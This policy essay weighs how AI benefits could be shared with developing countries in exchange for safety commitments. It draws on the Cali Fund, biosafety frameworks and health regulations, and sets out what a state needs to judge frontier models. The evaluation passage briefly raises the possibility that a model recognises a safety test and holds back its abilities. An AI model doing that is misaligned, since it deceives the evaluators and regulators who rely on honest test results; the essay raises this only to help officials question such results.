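| Training | Universities, companies, safety institutes | Officials and engineers | Counting how many people still do the work years later | Very little |

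One AI model can serve millions of people, whereas a dose of vaccine is used up on one. But the model that translates a medical leaflet may also help somebody break into a bank. The main difficulty is that the kinds of access that give a country the most independence also allow the least control over misuse.

Downloadable weights, the trained parameters of a model, give users the most independence. A hospital in Accra with its own copy can keep patients' records in the building and keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt. But a criminal with a copy is just as independent, and can strip out the model's safeguards with a modest amount of further training. The developer cannot take the copies back.

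Under supervised access, the model stays on the developer's computers and people send requests to it over the internet. The developer can check who its users are, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, including a hospital's. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A health ministry would want better protection than a lawsuit, such as a long notice period and an outside body to decide whether the developer had a good reason to close an account.

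Computing power falls between weights and supervised access. A university could use a small allocation to adapt an existing model to Amharic, but not to train a frontier model. For larger allocations, the owner would need to know roughly what each user was running, which is easier if the chips stay in the owner's data centre. Hours are simple to count, but an agreement would also have to name the chip, because an hour on an old chip may provide only a fraction of the computation of an hour on a new one.

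Safety tools and evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, are unusual because the country that shares them also gains. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) argues that if the British and American safety institutes shared their methods, companies would face fewer conflicting demands from different countries, and developers would have fewer places with weak standards to move to. The main exception is tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous to share. An institute could run such a test for a partner and send only the score. Since the institutes have their own reasons to share most of this, developing countries should not give up much in return for it.

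### Proposals from researchers

The best-known proposal deals with profits far larger than any company makes today. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that amount to a noticeable share of the world economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that band the company gives away |
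|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. If it were exactly $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion on its profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and $200 billion on the second trillion.

The argument for the clause is mostly that companies should sign before they have a windfall. A company that thinks a windfall is unlikely loses little by signing now, and may gain goodwill from its staff, the public and governments that might otherwise tax the profits heavily. Once it has the windfall, it has much less reason to sign. Rich countries' handling of COVID-19 vaccines supports this, since they promised doses more readily than they gave them up.

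A company can also withdraw a promise it made early. From 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and pledged anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. That stake may be worth a great deal, but people in Ghana or Nepal had no say in the exchange. A windfall clause would need to give somebody outside the company the right to sue. It would also do little to persuade a government to join an agreement in 2027, because the money might never come.

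*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines benefits that could arrive sooner. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, considers sharing resources such as chips and data, access to AI systems, and part of the proceeds from selling AI. The reasons it gives for sharing are economic development, more technological independence for poorer countries, and stronger partnerships on AI governance. A government may have to choose between these aims. For example, cheap access to an American chatbot might raise incomes quickly but make the country more dependent on one supplier.

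Sharing may also suit the countries that build AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Dennis and colleagues, who suggest that these countries may see it as a way to win more of the world market. Companies have already begun to do this in India. In late 2025 OpenAI gave users there a free year of a paid version of ChatGPT, and Google offered 18 free months of its premium service to customers of the country's largest mobile network. Treaty negotiators should therefore ask for things the market does not supply, such as a guaranteed price after the free period or a service that works properly in Hausa.

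Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the 2023 Bletchley summit, makes the safety case for including poorer countries. AI abilities that only a few countries have today will probably spread. If just one country then fails to stop people publishing tools that help design biological weapons, every other country is exposed. Leading AI countries therefore have a reason to pay for wide membership even if they don't care about development. The argument is strongest for countries with skilled engineers and data centres, and weaker for very poor ones, where hardly anybody could build such a tool soon.

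*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan et al., 2024), a later paper from the Oxford Martin School's AI governance programme, tried to reconcile access with security. It compares options ranging from countries building their own models to controlled use of models built by others, and pairs wider access with assurances about safety. An agreement could apply this in stages. A country might start with supervised access to ordinary models, then get more computing power or fewer restrictions once its regulator had shown it could investigate misuse.

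Other researchers propose new institutions to share the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool money from member states and development programmes, then buy or build AI systems for people whom companies serve badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a body, created by treaty, that would develop advanced AI and divide the benefits among participating states. To prevent misuse, it would select its researchers partly through security checks. Countries that supplied few of the researchers would have to trust the others about what AI the body had built and how valuable it was.

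O'Keefe has also proposed a bargain between governments in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undermining the arrangement, partly by controlling exports of advanced chips. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada could not take the reactor back. Downloadable weights carry the same risk, because a recipient could misuse them and the supplier could not take them back. Supervised access leaves the supplier in control of the system, much as a country that sells electricity to a neighbour keeps control of its reactor.

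### Offers from the UN and New Delhi

Governments and the United Nations have mostly discussed sharing AI's benefits without asking for restraint in return. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. According to the South Centre brief on the summit, the idea came from his High-level Advisory Body on AI, and his 2025 report on voluntary financing said the fund would help give every country a minimum level of AI capacity.

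The summit's declaration also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources, and of a planned Trusted AI Commons, which would collect technical tools, tests and good practice. The commons could help regulators that have no tests of their own. None of these plans requires companies to supply anything or makes benefits depend on rules for dangerous models.

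There is a good case for unconditional help, since a child in Malawi should not lose an AI tutor because her government refused to sign a treaty. But it leaves benefits separate from commitments to restraint. Governments have endorsed sharing benefits without binding anyone to provide them, and none has offered the exchanges of benefits for restraint that researchers have designed.

### The Cali Fund

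The closest precedent for a levy on AI companies is the Cali Fund, which governments created at a 2024 conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Cali, Colombia. Companies that profit from genetic sequence data pay into a common pool, so nobody has to prove which organism a medicine came from. IDDRI, a French policy institute, notes that many developing countries had long called for such a fund.

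Governments suggested that each company pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue every year, but payment is voluntary. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the UN had hoped to raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. It also lists AI firms among the industries that should contribute, along with drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies.

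By October 2026 the fund had received $7,085, as The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports. It came from three companies:

- Prozomix, a British firm, paid $5,000.
- E-BIOM, a Belgian firm, paid $1,085.
- TierraViva AI, a British firm, paid $1,000.

Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

Companies gave several reasons for holding back. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations called the rates "commercially unrealistic", according to Sherrington and Healy, and wanted each company to choose its own amount. It also asked for a guarantee that a payment to the fund would replace any payment for sequence information under national or international law. The second request is more reasonable, because a company cannot tell what its payment covers if thirty countries might charge it again.

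Competition is probably the main obstacle to contributions. Juliette Landry of IDDRI told AFP (published in The Straits Times) that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Governments could address this with a law that applied to all companies, but according to Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, no country had passed or was even discussing a law to encourage contributions. Third World Network considers it a success for developing countries that each government carries out the decision through its own measures, because this let them keep control of their own rules. But most of the large companies are subject to the laws of other governments, which have done nothing.

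Vaccine makers have paid most of their expected contributions to WHO's influenza programme because they need its virus samples. But companies can ignore the Cali Fund without losing access to sequence data, because the databases are open.

### What the Yerevan conference decided

The parties to the Convention met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts. World Resources Institute's *COP17 Signals Commitment to Protect Nature, but Finance and Implementation Lag* (2026) adds that they reaffirmed support for the Cali Fund. They did not make it compulsory.

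*Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the draft decision by the president of the Convention on Biological Diversity's conference, keeps both indicative rates. It sets up a working group, if funding is available, to report to the next conference in 2028. Companies that pay would receive yearly certificates on a trial basis, and governments would submit information on what legal effect the certificates should have. The draft also allows some early payments to countries and communities, but only once the fund holds $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the rate it raised money in its first 20 months.

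The draft invites views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence information, and the answer could matter to AI developers. A company that trains a model specifically to design proteins clearly uses this information, but so might one that trains a general-purpose model on genetic databases along with much of the internet. Under a broad definition, the second company could owe a share of its whole revenue.

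An older fund, under the international treaty on crop genetic resources, has a similar problem. The treaty lets plant breeders obtain seed samples from a shared system. *ITPGRFA GB 11 Highlights* (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ecuador contrasted the more than 7 million samples supplied with the lack of benefit-sharing payments. Norway's government contributes an amount equal to 0.1% of all seed sales in the country, so the fund does not have to wait for individual companies to volunteer. Developing countries as a group wanted a subscription, which they considered the only predictable model, while the North American governments warned that compulsory upfront payments would discourage users.

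### A hypothetical levy on one company

Suppose Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid an AI levy at the Cali Fund's rates, although no such levy exists. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion and its profit about $132 billion.

| Basis | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.1% of $403 billion | $403 million |
| Profit | 1% of $132 billion | $1.32 billion |

The smaller payment is more than 50,000 times what the Cali Fund has collected. But if 130 developing countries shared it equally, each would get about $3 million, enough for a small regulator but far too little for a large data centre. Raising the $3 billion that Guterres wants would take seven or eight companies of Alphabet's size paying at the revenue rate.

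OpenAI is still losing money, so it would owe nothing under a levy on profit. A levy on revenue would reach it, but nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and the company would object to paying an AI levy on that. Governments could tax only AI revenue, but companies that build AI into search engines and office software would then have to decide how much of each sale to count as AI revenue. Taxing total revenue at a low rate would be cruder but harder to avoid.

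A fund also needs a rule for dividing the money. The Yerevan draft would distribute the countries' half mostly by an index of biodiversity, with smaller parts shared equally or weighted by income. AI has no obvious equivalent of the biodiversity index. If the money were divided by population, China and India would get about two-fifths of it, although China has leading AI companies. Equal shares make more sense for the money that funds regulators, because a regulator costs a small country nearly as much as a large one. The rest could be divided according to poverty.

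Norway's method seems the most promising for AI. The governments that host large developers could pay a sum equal to a fixed share of those companies' sales, and recover it through taxes if they wished. Poorer countries would then depend on a few finance ministries, which also have a weak record of meeting such commitments. Carbon Brief notes that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Still, a government that signs a treaty with a fixed formula is easier to hold to account than a thousand companies that haven't signed it.

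### Have free models already delivered the benefit?

Developing countries can already download capable AI models, many of them Chinese, without making any commitments in return. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's services two to four times as much as people in other regions.

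Free models weaken any offer of basic access to AI in exchange for safety commitments. A Kenyan clinic that needs help summarising patients' notes may do well with a free model, even one some months behind the best. Governments are also competing to supply AI. Since July 2025 the United States has promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software, partly to keep countries from relying on China. A government with two competing suppliers can refuse safety terms from either unless both insist on the same ones.

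Somebody still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run free weights, and the weights come with no guarantee that anyone will fix them when they fail. A company could also stop releasing its models, because it gives them away only while that suits its business. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. If the releases stopped, a country whose tax office relies on one family of models might have to start paying or keep using an old version. An agreement could offer chip time, technical support and a promise of continued supply, all of which would be useful even to a country with plenty of free models.

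The harder problem is that an AI risk agreement might restrict the free models. Developing countries would then be giving up something they already have, and could end up worse off even if they were offered "access to AI" in return. Suppose an agreement delayed every powerful open-weight release by six months for testing. Kenya's clinics would go without each new model's improvements for those six months. The developer could make up for this by giving them supervised access to the new model until the weights came out, at no more than the cost of running the old one. This would cost the developer far less than the sales it would lose if the agreement banned the release.

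For some models, however, six months of testing might show that nobody should publish the weights. Payment would not make publication safe, so supervised access would have to be permanent. Developing countries would have good reason to refuse this arrangement unless they helped judge the tests, since companies that sell access profit when free rivals disappear.

### Would benefits buy compliance?

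One objection to sharing benefits is that a government might sign the agreement, receive its computing power and then neglect the rules. This would be easy with AI, because other countries would not see most of what a poorer member would promise to do, such as investigating misuse or inspecting data centres.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests that the problem is manageable. Its fund pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. It has often paid in instalments, releasing the next one after checks that the country had met its target. By 2010, developing countries had almost completely stopped using CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. This was easier than it would be for AI, because substitutes were available and inspectors knew what to measure.

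An AI agreement could also deliver benefits in instalments, but only those that can be withdrawn, such as annual funding or chip time from a cloud company. Model weights that a country has downloaded and skills that its engineers have learned can't be taken back. Supervised access is easy to withdraw, so it is useful for enforcement but makes recipients nervous. The agreement would need to ensure that hospitals and other essential services aren't cut off because a ministry filed a report late.

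The objection also leaves out the givers, who were at least as likely to default in the cases above. By late 2021, rich governments had delivered only a small part of the vaccines they had promised, and companies have paid the Cali Fund almost nothing. If the promised benefits do not arrive, poorer countries should be able to suspend some of their duties, but never the duty to warn about an attack in progress.

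### Does payment turn safety into a transaction?

Offering people money to do the right thing may also make them less willing to do it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store near their homes. About half said they would. When the researchers added that residents would be compensated, support fell to about a quarter. Some people had seen accepting the store as a civic duty, and the money seems to have turned it into a deal they did not like.

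A similar worry came up in Yerevan. Forest & Finance, a network of campaign groups, criticised markets in biodiversity credits in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), saying that "communities' rights cannot be traded away". It demanded that the system for sequence information share benefits fairly, but objected to letting buyers pay for permission to do harm. An AI company should not be able to obtain such permission either, for example by giving a country free chips in return for waiving safety tests on a model used in its hospitals.

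Countries can also use benefits to buy votes. Critics accused Japan for years of using aid to win small countries' support in the International Whaling Commission, though the Japanese government denied it. If the United States or China could decide which members of an AI agreement received computing power, it could reward members for voting to weaken the rules. Allocating computing power by a published formula that applied to every member would make this harder.

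The Swiss result probably applies less to governments than to villagers. A finance minister in Dakar has to justify the cost of a new regulator, and will not feel insulted by an offer to cover it. In the pandemic talks, developing countries have themselves asked for benefits, while it was European diplomats who complained about a transactional approach. It would also be odd to expect the poorest members to work for nothing when the companies that create most of the risk charge for their products.

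The objection is still useful for deciding what to pay for. Covering the cost of a duty, such as running an incident-reporting office in Senegal, is unlikely to corrupt anyone's motives. A general reward for joining is harder to defend, but may be necessary when an agreement asks a country to give up free models it already uses. Neither payment should depend on how the country votes.

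## The capacity to use the rights won

An office in Senegal that receives reports of AI failures is useful only if somebody there can tell a serious report from a trivial one. Biosafety officials faced the same problem in 2002, when Zambia was free to refuse American maize but had to send scientists abroad to determine whether it should.

The Cartagena Protocol gives an importing country 270 days to decide on a genetically modified seed. To use that time well, the country needs a biologist who can judge the exporter's risk assessment, a laboratory that can check the shipment and a lawyer who can write a refusal that will survive a court challenge, and it has to fund them even in years when nobody applies.

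### What a national biosafety framework contains

In June 2001, two years before the Protocol took effect, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began helping developing countries to draft national biosafety frameworks. Most of the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that supports developing countries' work under environmental treaties. A framework is everything a country uses to control modified organisms, and it normally has five parts:

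- a government policy on biotechnology
- a law, with regulations that set out who needs permission for what
- a procedure for handling applications, including risk assessment
- inspectors, monitoring and penalties
- ways to inform the public and hear its views

UNEP's toolkits took officials through the drafting step by step, and reviewers for the GEF found them broadly consistent with the Protocol.

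*Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016) gives the fullest account of the results. The project reached 123 countries and cost the GEF about $34 million, or roughly $275,000 per country before subtracting the cost of project management and regional workshops. UNEP planned to finish in three and a half years, but it took more than ten, and the last country finished in November 2011.

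Most of the countries produced a written framework, but far fewer had a working system. Risoli and Niggebrügge estimated from a sample of 37 frameworks that 25–30% of countries had made steady progress towards putting theirs into practice. About as many had taken no significant steps. The rest had some parts of a system, such as a law or a named authority, but lacked others, such as regulations on how officials should handle an application.

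The help worked best in countries that already had a biosafety system it could fit into, which were the ones that needed it least. The GEF's own evaluators had already found this in 2005, after visiting 11 countries and reviewing 38 frameworks. According to the GEF's summary, they also concluded that the projects had too little money and made too little allowance for how complicated each country was. A biosafety law involves the ministries of farming, health, trade and the environment, which often want different things, and a change of government can mean that drafting has to start again.

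### Staff, laboratories and budgets

The newest figures come from the Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, a running tally of governments' fifth national reports on the Protocol. The regional numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Governments reporting that | All countries | Africa | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| The necessary national measures are fully in place | 64 of 149 | About 13 of 43 | About 13 of 36 |
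| Their biosafety budget is adequate | 38 of the 101 that answered | None of about 27 | About 8 of 26 |
| They have enough qualified staff | 52 of the 136 that have any | About 4 of 41 | About 10 of 31 |

No African government with a biosafety budget called it adequate, while nearly a third of officials in Asia were satisfied with theirs. Officials in both regions had the same reason to call their budgets inadequate, since they were reporting to a body that advises donors. About 16 of the African governments with qualified staff had four or fewer such people.

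The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) found that 77% of the countries it compared had the equipment to monitor or manage modified organisms, a share that had not changed since the early 2010s. Only 35% had predictable funding for building capacity. Some governments had found extra money beyond their normal budgets, but more than a third of those had raised less than $50,000, enough to pay for a workshop and some test kits.

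Risoli and Niggebrügge thought it moderately unlikely that countries would keep paying for their systems. A biosafety office competes with clinics and schools for money, and a finance minister can easily conclude that an office that receives no applications needs no funding.

Many offices had no applications to decide. By 2012 only 28 of the 147 parties eligible for GEF money had decided on an actual application, and ten countries had made 93% of the decisions. South Africa was the only African country among the ten. Elsewhere, officials had been trained to assess risks but had never assessed one. The evaluators sensibly wanted more practical training with real cases, but training cannot replace regular work on applications.

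### The Biosafety Clearing-House

Countries with small regulatory authorities can save effort by drawing on other countries' work. This is one purpose of the Biosafety Clearing-House, where governments post their laws, contacts, decisions and risk assessments. An official in Malawi can read how the Philippines assessed a modified maize before assessing the same one. A UNEP project approved in 2004 with a budget of $14.9 million gave 112 countries training and computer support so that they could use the database.

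When governments post a decision, they now nearly always post the risk assessment too. The database held assessments for 79% of its decisions in 2012 and 96% in 2020. But nobody knows how many decisions governments never posted, and the simpler records have obvious gaps.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) names 13 parties that had not listed the authority responsible for biosafety. It also lists 25 parties with no contact for emergency warnings, including Brazil, one of the world's largest growers of modified crops. If an experimental crop spread from Paraguay into Brazil, an official in Asunción could not find out from the protocol's database whom to call. Seven countries said they had some biosafety measures but had posted either none of them or only the old draft framework from the UNEP project. The committee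 also found many illegal or accidental shipments that governments had mentioned in their national reports but never entered in the database, where neighbouring countries would have looked for them.

Governments have become better at submitting reports. By June 2026, 135 parties, or 78%, had submitted their fifth report, helped by GEF money, regional workshops and repeated reminders. They have been much slower to pass laws. In 2022 the parties noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had fully introduced the necessary measures, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Four years later the committee was still following 18 countries' plans to adopt such measures, and it acknowledged that the officials who draft a law cannot make a parliament pass it. Much the same could happen under an AI agreement. Reminders and a small grant will produce a report, but creating a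 regulator with legal powers requires support from politicians who may have no interest in the subject.

### Core capacities for health emergencies

Health officials measure capacity in more detail. The International Health Regulations require every country to be able to detect an outbreak, report it and respond, from the village clinic to the international airport. Each year governments score themselves on 15 core capacities, including laboratories, disease surveillance, staff, financing and infection control in hospitals. They rate 35 indicators from 1 to 5, and WHO converts the ratings into percentages.

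In recent years WHO's African region has averaged roughly 50%, compared with about 65% worldwide. The South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions have been close to the world average or a little above it, but their averages combine countries such as Thailand and Singapore with much poorer neighbours.

Governments may score their own preparedness generously, so WHO also organises evaluations by outside experts for countries that volunteer. Even an accurate score may not predict how a country will perform in a crisis. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that COVID-19 infection rates had little to do with preparedness scores and more to do with trust in government and in other people.

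Capacity is still useful. In September 2024, Rwanda had its first outbreak of Marburg, a relative of Ebola that often kills half of its victims. Rwanda confirmed 66 cases, 15 of them fatal. It got experimental vaccines and drugs from abroad quickly, but it also had the laboratories to find the cases and hospitals able to keep most of the patients alive.

The Health Regulations originally gave countries until June 2012 to build their core capacities, but only about a fifth said they had done so. Most of the others asked for two more years, and many then asked for another two. Countries that still fell short faced no penalty, and it is hard to see how a penalty would have helped a country that lacked a laboratory.

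### Money for preparedness

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. Under them, governments promise to maintain or increase their own spending "as necessary" and to work together on financing. The amendments also created a coordinating mechanism, which developing countries accepted in place of a new fund and which the Pandemic Agreement would also use. Neither the amendments nor the agreement commits anyone to a specific amount of money.

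WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that developing countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began making grants in 2023:

| Grants | Amount |
|---|---|
| First round, July 2023 | $338 million |
| Second round, late 2024 | $418 million |
| Fast-track grants for mpox, 2024 | $129 million |
| Total | $885 million |

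The total would cover the estimated gap for about one month. It is the amount awarded, not the amount laboratories have received. The grants go through organisations such as the World Bank, WHO and UNICEF, and countries spend them over several years.

Meanwhile, donors were withdrawing much larger amounts. The United States closed its aid agency in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimated that health aid from all donors fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025. WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%. About 70% of the 108 country offices it surveyed in the spring of 2025 reported that the cuts had disrupted work on health emergencies.

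Some of this capacity was vulnerable to the loss of one donor's funding. The global network of measles laboratories, which had more than 700 members in 2025, relied on about $8 million a year from the United States for its running costs. Other donors could easily have afforded that, but they had never needed to pay, so no arrangement existed for sharing the cost when the American money stopped.

### What a state needs for AI

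A country can help govern frontier AI models without building them. This takes much less capacity, but most African and Asian governments lack some of it.

| What the state needs | What it is for | A cheap way to start |
|---|---|---|
| People who can read a safety evaluation | Judging a developer's claims | A team of three to five on permanent salaries |
| Access to models | Checking those claims and testing local languages | Ordinary paid access, with special access for some tests |
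| Computing power | Running open-weight models | One powerful server, or rented time |
| Incident reporting | Learning of failures and warning others | A desk in the existing cybersecurity team |
| Legal authority | Demanding documents and suspending a harmful service | Amending consumer, telecoms or data protection law |

Officials need technical skill to interpret a model evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that its model could not help a novice to grow a dangerous virus. A competent reader would ask whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards, how many attempts they made, whether the model could search the internet, and whether it might have recognised the test and held back. An official who does not know to ask these questions cannot judge the developer's claim that the model is safe.

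Testing a model needs far less computing power than training one. A server with eight top-end chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars and can run many of the large open-weight models. Simple tests of a model that runs on the developer's own computers need only a laptop and a modest budget for fees. More serious tests may need access before release or a version without safeguards, and the developer has to agree to provide either.

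AI incident counts depend partly on whose incidents get noticed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, says that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The numbers come from a monitor run by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The monitor finds incidents in news reports, so much of the growth may reflect more press coverage. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a clinic in Mali, the monitor will not count it unless a journalist reports it. A national reporting desk would be able to record incidents that the monitor misses.

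On legal authority, Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy in July 2025, but these are mostly soft law that nobody can enforce. Nigeria's pending bill does not sort AI systems by risk, and critics say Kenya's lacks effective means of enforcement.

The gaps are wider for severe risks. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, published *Risky Business*, which covered 141 countries in the Global South. Only 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies dealt with the possibility of AI helping someone build a biological weapon. A government could act on this without regulating AI, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. Some of the biosafety laboratories from the 2000s might be useful again.

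### Where the chips and evaluators are

AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset, and China about 15%. Okolo and Raji report that the United States also has nearly half of the world's data centres of all kinds. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so a chatbot would not reach most of the population even if the government had the chips to run it.

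India has done the most to change its own position. By early 2026 its government was offering Indian companies and researchers subsidised use of more than 38,000 AI chips, far more than any African government has.

Skilled people are also scarce, and many move abroad. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers work outside their home countries, although they also list Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Lagos and Johannesburg among the cities where AI work is growing. There is no good count of people who can evaluate a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Most seem to work for the developers or for a few institutes and non-profit groups in Britain and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff.

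Asia has several public AI safety institutes. Japan, Singapore and South Korea set theirs up in 2024. India announced one in January 2025 that spreads the work among universities, and China launched a network of existing institutions the next month. The city of Beijing has its own AI safety institute, which helped write the World Internet Conference report. In Africa, Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes but has no large institute of its own and has taken part through existing government bodies. ILINA, a small non-profit programme in Nairobi, trains African researchers in AI safety.

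### What AI capacity programmes have delivered

Announcements are easier to find than evidence of what an official in Accra can now do that she could not do three years ago.

| Source | Delivered | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Assessments of national readiness by UNESCO; resolutions on capacity | A $3 billion Global Fund for AI |
| China | Short workshops for officials from developing countries | A World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed in 2025 |
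| India | Subsidised chips for Indian users; guides for policymakers | Shared collections of safety tools and successful AI projects; a network of scientific institutions |
| AI safety institutes | Joint tests of models, with Kenya taking part | Wider sharing of methods |

UNESCO's readiness assessments have covered dozens of countries. They identify gaps in a government's capacity, which is a useful start, but they don't fill them. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in July 2024 and invited officials from nearly 40 countries to a workshop in Shanghai that September. A workshop can introduce people who later help each other, but a week is too short to learn how to evaluate a frontier model.

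Most of what the New Delhi summit produced was also documents. The South Centre describes a playbook on resilient AI infrastructure, another on helping workers through the changes AI brings, and a platform for copying successful AI projects. A planning ministry might find these helpful, but none of them pays for a regulator.

The safety institutes have run a smaller but more practical exercise. In 2025 Kenya joined Singapore, Japan and others in testing how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Kenyan participants could judge answers that evaluators in London could not read, so the other institutes also learned from them. This is probably the best kind of training available, because the trainees produce a result that somebody needs, but it reached only a few people.

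### Core funding or project funding

UNEP's framework project gave each country enough to run a small office for about a year. An office of five AI specialists in Dakar would cost $300,000 a year if each specialist cost $60,000, including equipment and rent. Project funding can cover a server or the drafting of a law, but it is a poor way to pay salaries because staff start looking for other jobs as the end date approaches.

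Applying for projects also takes effort that small authorities can hardly spare. Third World Network reports that in 2026 developing countries again complained about slow access to GEF money through its partner agencies and asked for direct access. Parties to the Protocol had already asked for simpler applications and for the GEF to consider a separate fund for biosafety, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Biosafety competes with forests and wildlife for the same money, and donors who want publicity will choose wildlife.

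Donors can stop core funding suddenly. An AI agreement could promise each small regulator ten years of funding, fixed for the first five years and then declining as the regulator's own government takes over. Several donors would contribute, so that no single one could close the office by withdrawing. Donor governments would have to pay the first years' money into the fund in advance. They would probably dislike this, but it would have kept the measles laboratories running for years.

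### National or regional bodies

Not every country needs its own evaluators. The GEF (2006) suggested that countries invest in biosafety laboratories together as well as separately, and southern African countries set up a network of laboratories that detect modified organisms. But regional projects remained rare. Risoli and Niggebrügge found only one under way, in the Caribbean. This was partly because the GEF divides much of its money among individual countries, so a government that joins a regional project may have to give up some of its own share.

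Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, has helped to spread genetic sequencing from about seven African countries in 2019 to more than 40. It did this through a few stronger laboratories, which sequenced samples for their neighbours while training them, rather than through one central laboratory.

The case for regional bodies is stronger for AI than for seeds. Each country needs some local science to judge modified maize, but the same AI model, with the same dangerous abilities, is available in both Zambia and Ghana. One African team of 30 good evaluators could test it for the whole continent, and a developer might give that team special access that it would not give to 54 separate governments.

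National governments have to keep some of the work. A regional team in Nairobi cannot order a bank in Lagos to switch off a faulty system, and may not have anyone who reads Wolof. Each government would still need a few people who understand the team's reports and have the power to act on them. Smaller countries would also want a say in which models the team tests first, because otherwise it will end up serving its host country.

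### Training before or after duties begin

UNEP was right to start its project before the Protocol took effect. But many countries received training years before they had an application to practise on, while others became bound by the Protocol long before their frameworks were ready. The Health Regulations set one deadline for all countries and later extended it for most of them.

The World Trade Organization used a better method in its agreement on customs procedures, which took effect in 2017. Each developing country sorts the duties into three groups. It carries out the first group at once and the second after a delay it chooses. The duties in the third group begin only after the country has received help and built the capacity to meet them. If the help does not arrive, the country can ask for more time.

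An AI agreement could work the same way. Kenya might accept a duty to warn other countries about serious incidents immediately, since this needs little more than a phone line and someone to staff it. It could put inspecting data centres in the third group. A government might be tempted to put every duty there, so the agreement should list a few that nobody can postpone. Donors would at least have a reason to pay promptly, because paying late would postpone the duties they care about.

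Training should continue once the duties start. Officials could take turns working for a few months at an institute that tests models every week, then go home and teach. Some would stay abroad for the higher salary, so the programme should train more people than it needs.

### Does capacity-building export the donor's rules?

Those who fund training also decide what it teaches. The GEF (2006) acknowledges that critics called its biosafety support "not neutral". Some thought it was biased against the biotechnology industry, and others thought it was biased against the industry's opponents. The complaints led the GEF's council to order an evaluation in November 2004.

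Complaints from both directions do not prove that the GEF was fair. Helping countries apply the Protocol meant teaching them its approach, including precaution, which the United States had resisted. Meanwhile, the American government paid for its own biosafety programme in Africa, and campaigners accused it of making things easier for American seed companies. As a result, a small ministry might receive a draft law from each side.

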